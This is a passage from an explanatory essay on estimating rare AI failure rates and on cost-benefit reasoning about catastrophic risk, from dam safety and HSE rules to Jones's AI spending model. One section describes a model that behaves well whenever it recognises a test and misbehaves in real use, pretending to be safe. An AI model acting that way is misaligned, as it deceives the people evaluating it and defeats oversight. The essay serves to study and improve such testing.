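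To estimate the failure rate, they generate 1,024 new rollouts at that setting and judge each one. In the example, 124 failed, or about 12 per cent. They then calculate how fast the probability of each failing answer rises with $\alpha$, using token probabilities they already have. The average over the failing answers gives the slope $s$ of the logarithm of the failure rate. If the line stays straight all the way down, the trained model's failure rate is

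$$p_{\text{trained}} \approx p_{4.5} \times e^{-5.5s}$$

because $\alpha$ has to fall by 5.5, from 4.5 to −1. With a slope of 1.5, chosen here for illustration, the estimate would be one in 32,000. With a slope of 1.7 it would be one in 95,000. A small error in the slope therefore has a large effect.

Even so, 37 of the 41 estimates that Reichherzer and colleagues checked were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000. Some of those counts took hundreds of thousands of rollouts. In a larger set of short coding tasks, direct counting with only 1,024 rollouts per rate found no failures for 30 of 49 rates.

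Importance sampling on the same rollouts did about as well as extrapolation when the failure could take only one form. It did much worse on some longer programs, where the altered model rarely made the trained model's mistakes. In one case its estimate was about 77 times too low, while extrapolation's was only 31 per cent too high. But the altered model had written none of the failing programs found in the direct count for that case, so extrapolation was predicting one set of mistakes from another, and its accuracy there may have been partly luck. In two other cases, extrapolation's estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high.

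The researchers included only rates for which the direct count had found at least five failures. With fewer, they would have had little to check the estimates against, so the method is untested on failures too rare to count directly. The method also requires training that changed how often the failure occurs. If nobody has trained the model to avoid a failure, there may be no direction to reverse.

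### Training a model to fail

Yang and colleagues make the altered model by training a copy of the original to produce the rare event. They call this *iterative unalignment*, and it needs neither examples of the event nor earlier safety training. In their simplest tests the event was the appearance of a chosen word, such as "Sorceress" in a story that begins "Once upon a time". They repeat the following steps, 300 times in these tests:

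1. The current copy writes 128 answers.
2. The researchers calculate a score $S$ for each answer, based on how likely the copy was to choose the target word at each position. The score can guide the training even if the word never appears.
3. They calculate a penalty $R$ for how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original's.
4. They adjust the copy's fitted numbers to raise the average of $S - \lambda R$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.
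5. They increase $\lambda$ if the importance-sampling weights are too uneven, and reduce it if the weights are more even than necessary.

They then stop training, draw fresh answers from the copy and apply the importance sampling formula.

Without the penalty, the copy might learn to start every story with "Sorceress". It would then miss stories in which the original model would use the word later, just as the weighted coin misses 20 tails. To measure how uneven the weights are, Yang and colleagues use

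$$\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{n\sum w_i^2}$$

which is 1 if all $n$ weights $w_i$ are equal and about $1/n$ if one of them dominates. At first they apply this to all the answers. Once at least a tenth contain the event, they apply it only to those.

Tests of the method covered 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in two small models: GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with 2.6 billion. The single-word estimates could be checked because a model gives a probability for every possible next token, including those it doesn't choose. Adding up the target word's probabilities over a million ordinary rollouts gave its true frequency to within about 1 per cent.

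The method was tested on words that appear in between one in 100 million and one in ten million of GPT-2 Small's 50-token stories. It needed about 1,100 samples to estimate a word's rate to within a factor of ten of the true value in 95 per cent of cases. Direct counting would have needed about 92 million samples and, even after including the training of the copy, about 950 times as much compute.

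The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. When three words all had to appear, in any order, the largest reduction in computation, after accounting for training, was elevenfold, for a combination with a probability of about four in a million. For common combinations, training the copy took far more computation than counting directly.

A real failure might be harder to score than a chosen word. Suppose an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data. Yang and colleagues suggest that the score could reward the delete command alone, since this failure can't happen without it. But if the agent can also destroy data by overwriting it, a score based on deletion wouldn't guide the copy towards overwriting, and the estimated chance of data loss could be far too low. The weights might still look perfectly even, because they come only from the answers the copy wrote.

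### From test prompts to real use

All these methods estimate the rate of an event somebody has defined. To test in advance for an agent removing a customer from a gym's waiting list, a tester would have had to think of that possibility. Asking a judge whether an answer is harmful in any way covers more possibilities, but the judge will probably make more mistakes.

The rarer the failure, the more accurate the judge has to be. If a model fails once in ten million tasks and the judge wrongly flags one good result in a million, there will be about ten false alarms for every real failure. For two of the rates that Reichherzer and colleagues measured, every "failure" in the direct count was a program that loaded a file safely but mishandled an error. These programs failed the security test but didn't pose the danger it was meant to detect. People can correct such mistakes by rereading the few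 results that the judge flags, but a failure that the judge missed is much harder to find among the millions of results it approved.

An accurate estimate for a fixed set of prompts can also be wrong about how often a model fails in real use. Suppose a model fails 10 per cent of the time on one prompt in a million and never on the others. Its overall failure rate is one in ten million, or about a hundred failures in a billion tasks. A sample of 3,000 ordinary prompts would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including the dangerous one. If the sample misses it, measuring the failure rates of the sampled prompts more precisely won't reveal the risk.

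Angell and colleagues also did not test reasoning before answering or conversations with several turns, both of which are common in current AI systems, because of the computing cost. Their method requires access to a model's internal activity, and the "amplify, locate, estimate" method requires full token probabilities from two versions of the model. A developer has both kinds of access, but an outside tester of a closed model usually doesn't.

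A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 10,000 real tasks, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 99.9 per cent of test prompts. Testers would measure a failure rate of one in ten million, a thousand times too low. Better sampling would not correct this, because one in ten million is the true rate on those test prompts.

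The Alignment Research Center thinks the remaining 0.1 per cent could be useful, because a system that only pretends to be safe should occasionally mistake a test for real use. Such mistakes might be too rare for testers to find, but they would still give the system a higher probability of catastrophe than a safe one, and even a rough estimate might reveal the difference. Wu and Hilton suggest using a range of inputs so wide that every real input has some chance of appearing, and a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model could not meet it by accident. This would require a reliable catastrophe detector, which the Center says it does not know how to build. The probabilities might also be far lower than any that researchers have yet checked for real failures.

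Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using prompts from real users. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting these from past use or a small trial release, and continuing to measure the most dangerous prompts after the full release. Using real prompts is fairly simple for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. For an agent, testers would also have to recreate the files, websites and accounts it was using, and any mistake could reveal that it was a test.

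## When does a small chance of catastrophe justify paying for prevention?

Even a perfect estimate of how often a system will fail doesn't settle how much to spend on preventing the failure. That also depends on what the failure would cost, what prevention costs and how much of the risk it removes. Suppose a programme costs $C$ and removes a fraction $r$ of a probability $p$ of a loss $L$. Judged by expected value, the programme pays when

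$$p \times r \times L > C$$

For example, a country could spend $100 million on better control software for its dams and so remove a tenth of the chance of a flood that would do $100 billion of damage. The programme breaks even at

$$p = \frac{\$100\text{ million}}{0.1 \times \$100\text{ billion}} = 1\%$$

If the chance of such a flood over the software's lifetime is above 1 per cent, the programme is worth its cost. The answer moves quickly with $r$:

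| Fraction of the risk removed | Break-even chance of the flood |
|---|---|
| A half | 0.2% |
| A tenth | 1% |
| A hundredth | 10% |
| A thousandth | 100% |

In the last row, the programme only breaks even if the flood is otherwise certain.

The country is paying for a reduction in risk, $p \times r$, and at these prices the reduction must be at least 0.1 percentage points. A programme that halves a 0.4 per cent risk reduces it by 0.2 points, twice as much as one that removes a hundredth of a 10 per cent risk. So a small risk can be worth reducing if the remedy works well, and the size of a risk is not enough to justify a programme that hardly changes it.

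The cost and the probability must also cover the same period. Posner (2006) writes in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* that warning sirens and better emergency services would probably have been worth their cost before the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Moving people away from the coast would have saved more lives, but in most places it would probably have cost more than it was worth, because the costs of relocation recur every year and big tsunamis are rare.

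The size of the loss also depends on who bears it. If a company worth $10 billion runs the dams, it can lose at most $10 billion of the $100 billion, so for the company the same programme breaks even at a 10 per cent chance of a flood instead of 1 per cent. Refusing a precaution that society should want can therefore make financial sense for the company.

### How regulators price a small risk of death

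When a failure would kill people, the calculation needs a money value for each death prevented. Governments use the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 for a device that cuts their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. This is the current value of a statistical life in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes.

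Economists estimate such values by asking people, or by observing what they pay for bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The resulting $14.2 million isn't the price of any particular person's life, since nobody would agree to be killed for that amount and few people could pay it to be saved.

An analysis can also leave the value out, which in practice often means treating it as zero. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, because it considered its past estimates too uncertain. Lisa Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, objects that a wide range of possible benefits is more useful than no figure. For one large rule on fine particles,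 the EPA had expected costs of about $590 million in 2032 and benefits of over $22 billion, so the benefits could still exceed the costs even if the estimate were badly wrong.

British law deliberately favours safety when weighing risks against costs. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that a precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth.

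HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. At 2003 prices, HSE values those casualties at about £37 million in all. The chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 a year, or one in 4,000 over the plant's 25-year life. Removing the whole risk is therefore worth

$$\frac{1}{4{,}000} \times £37.1\text{ million} \approx £9{,}300$$

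HSE thinks that costs of up to about ten times the benefit might not be grossly disproportionate here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. The sum is small, even though 20 people could die, because their deaths are so unlikely.

Leaving out the probability can make such decisions look easier than they are. HSE also says it is obviously proportionate to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. At the same value per death, preventing those deaths is worth about £200 million. Even if spending can be up to ten times the expected benefit, £1 million is justified only if the chance of the explosion is at least one in 2,000, which is higher than the chance in the worked example.

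HSE doesn't leave everything to this arithmetic. A company can't use it to avoid established good practice, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets rough limits on the yearly risk of death to any one person:

- A risk above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for members of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.
- A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.
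- Anything in between is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

HSE considers a chance above one in 5,000 a year intolerable for a single industrial accident that would kill 50 or more people. It took this limit from a debate about the industrial sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, and warns that the limit may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam. HSE also believes society rejects some risks because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Under the break-even formula, by contrast, any loss can be ignored if its probability is low enough.

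### Pricing the end of humanity

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and legal scholar, applied cost-benefit analysis to the largest disasters in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He examined asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, and argued that rough calculations are useful even when the probabilities are little more than informed guesses. He thought society should do much more about all four. He set aside superintelligent machines because, some twenty years ago, they seemed to need decades of further science.

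According to a review in Mises Daily that ridicules the attempt, Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. That is about $100,000 for each person then alive, which is low by regulators' standards.

Posner's most disputed case was a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared that it might create a strange form of matter that would convert the whole Earth. According to The Harvard Crimson, Posner's figures implied 600 expected deaths over a decade, or about a one in ten million chance of losing six billion people. If that loss is valued at $600 trillion, avoiding the risk would be worth $60 million. All the physicists the Crimson consulted rejected the estimate.

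In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) reports that the laboratory's own experts put the upper limit on the risk anywhere from one in 50,000 to one in 500 billion a year, depending on their assumptions. With Posner's value for extinction, the most anyone should pay to avoid the risk would be between $12 billion and $1,200 a year. That range is too wide to guide a decision. Whether any probability of this kind can be trusted is a separate question.

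Parson was persuaded by Posner's case for taking all four risks more seriously. But he thought the case depended on separate arguments about each risk, and that Posner had developed the general method thinly and applied it unevenly.

### How much would it be worth to make AI safer?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts from a value of $10 million per life, which is typical of American policy. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the cost, and Jones suggests that spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year might be appropriate. He then has to adjust this figure for how well the spending works.

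Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many AI experts put the risk from AI higher than that, so Jones thinks similar spending could be worthwhile. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount. The cases also differ in $r$, because people knew that staying apart would reduce infections but know much less about what would make advanced AI safe.

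Jones's model deals with this using two parameters. Money can remove only a share $\varphi$ of the original risk $\delta_0$. Spending one whole year's GDP removes a fraction $\xi$ of that share, and each further year's GDP removes the same fraction of what is left. After a country has spent $X$ years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

$$\delta = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,(1-\xi)^{X}$$

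In his baseline, $\delta_0$ is 1 per cent and both $\varphi$ and $\xi$ are a half, so a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. The danger arrives after ten years, and the value of future generations is zero. Jones then calculates the share of GDP to spend each year until the danger arrives:

| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
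| Original risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Original risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Because all the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and in 65 per cent of runs it was at least 1 per cent. In 33 per cent of runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed the original risk to be as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13 per cent. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

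However, Jones's baseline result fails the break-even test on his own figures. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. It would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, a reduction worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The result fails because Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but his equation counts only one year of a ten-year programme's cost. As a result, giving up a tenth of income for 20 years costs no more in the model than giving it up for five.

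When all ten years are counted, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. Spending the first 1 per cent of a year's GDP would lower the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points. Jones values the life people would have left after ten years at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth about 0.42 per cent of a year's GDP, less than half its cost. The correction would also raise the share of simulations with no spending to well above a third.

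Large spending can still be reasonable, but the case for it depends on a higher risk or a better remedy. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. With an original risk of 5 per cent and his other baseline figures, the corrected calculation gives an optimal spending of about 8 per cent of GDP a year. His point that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth a great deal also still holds. In slides from August 2025, Jones called the argument from willingness to pay incomplete without an account of how effective the spending is.

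On his curve, the first billion dollars is barely more productive than the hundredth billion. In a neglected field, however, the first researchers might find the easiest improvements. If they do, a small programme could be worth its cost even when a huge one would not be. But they might also find nothing that works.

### Counting only people alive today

Two philosophers reach a similar conclusion by a simpler route. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, propose that the American government spend up to $400 billion over ten years on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they assume that the programme would cut the chance of one this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation runs:

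1. In a world of nine billion people, at least five in nine would die in such a catastrophe. A cut of 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the official range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and loses 7 per cent of its value each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

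About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The programme would therefore pay for itself even without counting the benefits to foreigners and future generations.

Most of these assumptions are cautious, but the reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, and Shulman and Thornley say that they lack the space to defend it fully. They find it plausible that, across a large set of worlds like ours, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their figures, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if the true reduction were half what they assume. They expect a reduction of 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

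The disagreement with Jones about effectiveness is much larger than that. On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points, so Shulman and Thornley assume that each dollar reduces risk more than 20 times as much. The two calculations cover different dangers, and pandemic defences may work better than AI safety research. But nobody has measured either figure, and this uncertainty matters more than the details of discounting.

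Nearly all of the $400 billion is for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so we can't judge from the total whether that part is worthwhile. Under their cautious values, spending $10 billion would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. This threshold is low, but a programme that had no effect would still miss it.

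Their argument is strongest for pandemics like Covid-19, which have happened about once a century and cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost. Here $p$ and $L$ are based on past pandemics, and only $r$ is a guess. Past software failures don't allow estimates of $p$ and $L$ for AI that are nearly as well grounded.

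Shulman and Thornley combine published estimates to put an average American's chance of dying in one of the unprecedented disasters this decade at about 1 per cent. That is roughly one in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit HSE suggests for members of the public. HSE did not design its limits for nuclear war or AI, and the estimates are largely personal judgements. But if the estimates are even roughly right, governments are accepting a risk from these disasters that a regulator would not normally accept from a chemical plant.

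### What prevention gives up

The cost $C$ includes more than the money spent. If the new dam software takes a month longer to install, and the dams would otherwise have produced extra electricity worth $2 billion a year, the delay costs another $167 million. This raises the break-even chance of a flood from 1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent.

For AI, the forgone benefits could be enormous. In earlier work, which he summarises in the same slides, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10 per cent a year. If people value extra income highly even when they are already rich, they should accept a 33 per cent risk. If extra income matters less as they get richer, that falls to 2 per cent or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even the more cautious people would accept a risk of about 25 per cent, because without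 AI they would face a higher risk of dying from diseases such as cancer.

This calculation is a good objection to precautions that delay useful technology for years, but a weak one to precautions that cause little delay, because those preserve most of the benefits. It also counts only the people who would make the trade, although extinction would end everyone's future.

Money spent on one danger cannot be spent on others. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) lists possible spending such as $40 million a year for pandemic research, $500 million for a telescope to look for asteroids, and $2 billion to protect power grids from an electromagnetic pulse. Each might pass a cost-benefit test on its own. But if ten dangers each seemed to justify spending 15 per cent of a country's income, the country could not pay for them all, and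 each payment would make the next a greater sacrifice.

A government with a limited budget should therefore compare what each programme achieves per dollar. The EPA estimated that the benefits of the fine-particle rule were about 37 times its costs. Shulman and Thornley's most cautious estimate for their catastrophe programme is 1.6 times, and their more generous one is over 20. On those numbers, cleaner air should come first. A rich country can afford both, but the fact that a programme's benefits exceed its costs is not enough to justify funding it while a better one still lacks money.

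### Paying to find out

The spending discussed so far buys safeguards, which lower the risk directly. Research can also be worth funding because it can show whether a safeguard is needed. Economists use the term *value of information* for the most that someone should pay for such knowledge.

Suppose engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the dams' control software contains a serious fault. If it does, the chance of the $100 billion flood is 5 per cent, and otherwise it is zero. New controls would cost $500 million and halve the danger. If the country has to decide now, the controls are worth

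$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$250\text{ million}$$

which is half their cost, so it should not buy them.

Now suppose a study could establish whether the fault exists. If it does, the controls are worth $2.5 billion, and buying them gains $2 billion. If it doesn't, the country keeps its money. The study has a 10 per cent chance of leading to that gain, so it is worth up to

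$$0.1 \times \$2\text{ billion} = \$200\text{ million}$$

Paying for research can therefore make sense even when the expected loss is too small to justify an expensive safeguard.

The study's value falls to about $138 million if it is less reliable, detecting a real fault 80 per cent of the time and raising a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is none. A study that can't change the decision is worth nothing. If the new controls cost $3 billion, for example, this study would have no value, because the controls would be too expensive even if the fault were certain to exist.

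Research also differs from a safeguard in when people have to pay for it. If a method takes eight years to develop and the danger may arrive in ten, waiting for clear evidence of the danger could leave too little time. On the other hand, the funder can stop. A ten-year programme at $10 million a year appears to cost $100 million. But if the funder reviews it after three years, with a 90 per cent chance of finding the danger small enough to stop, the expected cost is

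$$3 \times \$10\text{ million} + 0.1 \times 7 \times \$10\text{ million} = \$37\text{ million}$$

This works only if the funder decides beforehand what result would end the programme and keeps to that decision. Otherwise an inconclusive study can become a reason for another study. HSE lists research among the ways to respond to a risk, but warns of "paralysis by analysis", where people use the need for more information as an excuse to put off a decision.

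Asteroid surveys, for example, let astronomers replace a vague average risk with a prediction for each object whose orbit they calculate. By May 2006, according to Parson, they had catalogued 159 of an estimated 200 to 250 large asteroids that could pass close to the Earth. People then need to pay for a defence only if a survey finds an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, and the warning gives them time to build it.

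AI safety has no equivalent of a list of orbits, and an AI system's behaviour can change with its next round of training. But small projects can at least test whether a safeguard reduces failures we can already measure. That would give some evidence about $r$, on which Jones differs widely from Shulman and Thornley, before anyone commits hundreds of billions of dollars.

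## What if the probability itself cannot be trusted?

The break-even formula depends on $p$, the chance of the disaster. For the largest disasters, nobody can estimate $p$ by counting past cases, so the estimate comes from an expert's argument, which may be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg worked out how much this matters when the stated risk is very small.

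Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The overall probability is

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

where $\neg A$ means that the argument is unsound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is wrong, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand. This gives

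$$P(X) \approx 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

which is a thousand times the reported figure. If the report had put the risk at 10 per cent, the same doubt would have made almost no difference.

The same calculation applies to the dam's gate controls. Because the controls had a simple backup, engineers could claim that the controls would fail in one flood out of a million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the engineers missed something like the ice, in which case the controls would fail in one flood out of 1,000, the overall chance of failure in a flood is about one in 91,000.

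### How often are safety arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues collected indirect evidence. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted only about six papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one and ten in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Studies of hospital drug charts implied that staff got 1 to 2 per cent of doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. These rates are only a rough guide, because most of the statistical errors were in rounding or copying, which rarely overturn a conclusion, and because experts check a safety report more carefully than an ordinary paper.

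Rechecking the arithmetic also can't reveal missing physics. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of four to eight megatons because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The actual explosion was 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues then looked at particle colliders. One influential analysis of the Brookhaven collider, the machine that worried Posner, put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would add up to a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one mistake. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The safety case had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe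 it. When they corrected for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original limit.

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was about to start, and critics feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had answered with three arguments, each of which would matter only if the previous ones failed:

- Several different theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once.
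- A stable black hole would be dangerous only if it could quickly lose its electric charge, which known physics suggests it couldn't do.
- If it could, cosmic rays would have made similar black holes inside dense stars and destroyed them, yet astronomers can still see those stars.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure but still wanted more work. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive, $P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$ would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

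The collider may still have been safe. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, as the Brookhaven case suggests, so $P(X \mid \neg A)$ may be tiny. If it is one in a billion, the second term adds almost nothing. To estimate it, we have to ask how likely the disaster would seem to someone who had never heard the argument, and for a new kind of machine there is very little evidence to base that on.

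The firmer conclusion is that nobody should take extremely small stated risks literally. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind the collider's safety case spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$. The chance of an error in the calculation, even one as simple as a miscopied equation, is much higher than that.

Independent arguments reduce the problem, because they are unlikely to all be wrong. But physicists who learned the same theories may make the same mistakes, as programmers working separately did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

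One worry is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply does not apply when somebody has described a plausible way for a machine to do so.

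### Managers, engineers and the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly one in 100 flights, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one.

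Estimates for the main engines alone varied just as widely:

- NASA's managers said one in 100,000.
- Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said one in 10,000.
- NASA's own engineers at the Marshall centre said one in 300.
- An independent engineer who advised NASA said one or two in 100.

A safety officer estimated the reliability of the solid-fuel boosters by counting failures in earlier rocket flights. Out of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate a little below one in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a manned flight "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

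Officials also treated warnings as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber booster seal to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and they called this a safety factor of three. The design allowed for no erosion at all, so to Feynman the damage showed that nobody understood the seals. He was much happier with the flight software, where a separate group tested every version as if trying to prove it wrong.

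NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two was about 39 per cent if the risk per flight was one in 100, and about one in a million if it was one in 100,000. People remember this case because the pessimists were right, so it is weak evidence that engineers' estimates are usually better than managers'. It is better evidence for estimating risk by counting failures when there have been any.

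### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked what happens to cost-benefit analysis when nobody knows how widely the outcomes might vary. He called his result the dismal theorem. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Let future consumption be $C = e^Y$ times today's, and suppose $Y$ follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If forecasters know its standard deviation $s$, they can treat extremely bad outcomes as almost impossible.
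2. In practice they have to estimate $s$ from limited evidence. Averaging over all the values that $s$ might have turns the bell curve into a heavy-tailed distribution called Student's $t$. With 11 observations, an outcome ten standard deviations below the average has a chance of roughly one in a million, compared with about one in $10^{23}$ on the bell curve.
3. A utility function that economists commonly use makes an extra dollar worth $C^{-\eta}$, or $e^{-\eta Y}$, where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. If $\eta$ is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to people with half the consumption.
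4. The amount people should give up today for one guaranteed extra dollar in the future is proportional to the average of $e^{-\eta Y}$. As $Y$ falls, the value of the dollar grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power of $Y$. The average is therefore infinite.

More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough.

Weitzman didn't think people would really pay an unlimited amount. To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption that depends on the value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation. If that value is 100 years of consumption per person, the minimum is about 1 per cent of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 years, the minimum is about 0.1 per cent. Formally, the theorem is that willingness to pay grows without bound as the value of a statistical life rises.

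William Nordhaus, another leading climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are too narrow to cover many uncertain situations. He developed his objections in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010):

- The utility function makes zero consumption infinitely bad. If deflecting an asteroid that would end all consumption cost $10 trillion, society should pay even if the chance of impact were one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which no society would do.
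- A heavy tail is not enough. If the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to $c^k$, expected utility is finite whenever $k + 2 > \eta$. With $k = 1.5$ and $\eta = 2.5$ it is finite, and with $k = 1$ and $\eta = 3.5$ it is infinite.
- The theorem includes no policies. If nothing can stop the very largest asteroids, they are irrelevant to how much anyone should spend on asteroid defence.

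Nordhaus also found that past collapses in consumption didn't have a heavy enough tail for the theorem to apply. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck added that willingness to pay becomes finite once economists limit how much an extra dollar can be worth, and that a thin-tailed forecast can then justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman agreed that economists can easily remove the infinity by capping the utility function or cutting off the tail. But he said the answer would then depend on where they set the cap or cutoff, and that they have little evidence about where it should be.

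A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction $c$ of today's is $c/100$, and $\eta$ is 2. Counting only disasters that leave at least a fraction $D$ of today's consumption adds

$$\int_D^1 \frac{0.01}{c^2}\,dc = 0.01\left(\frac{1}{D} - 1\right)$$

to the value of a guaranteed future dollar. If the count stops at 1 per cent of today's consumption, this is about $1, and if it stops at 0.1 per cent, it is about $10. The difference comes entirely from disasters with a total probability below one in 10,000. Nordhaus's asteroid is a good reason to reject an infinite answer, but it doesn't help anyone choose between $1 and $10.

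Weitzman's argument applies only to dangers with no clear upper limit. He accepted that it does not affect most cost-benefit analyses, because the possible losses are limited, as with the failure of an airline's booking system. Nordhaus's point about policy also applies to safety work, since a heavy tail is a reason to fund a programme only if the programme would make the worst outcomes less likely.

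### Estimates of catastrophe from AI

No AI system has ever caused a global catastrophe, so researchers ask people how likely one is. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The experts gave about a one in three chance that machines far more intelligent than people would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, categories that cover much more than extinction.

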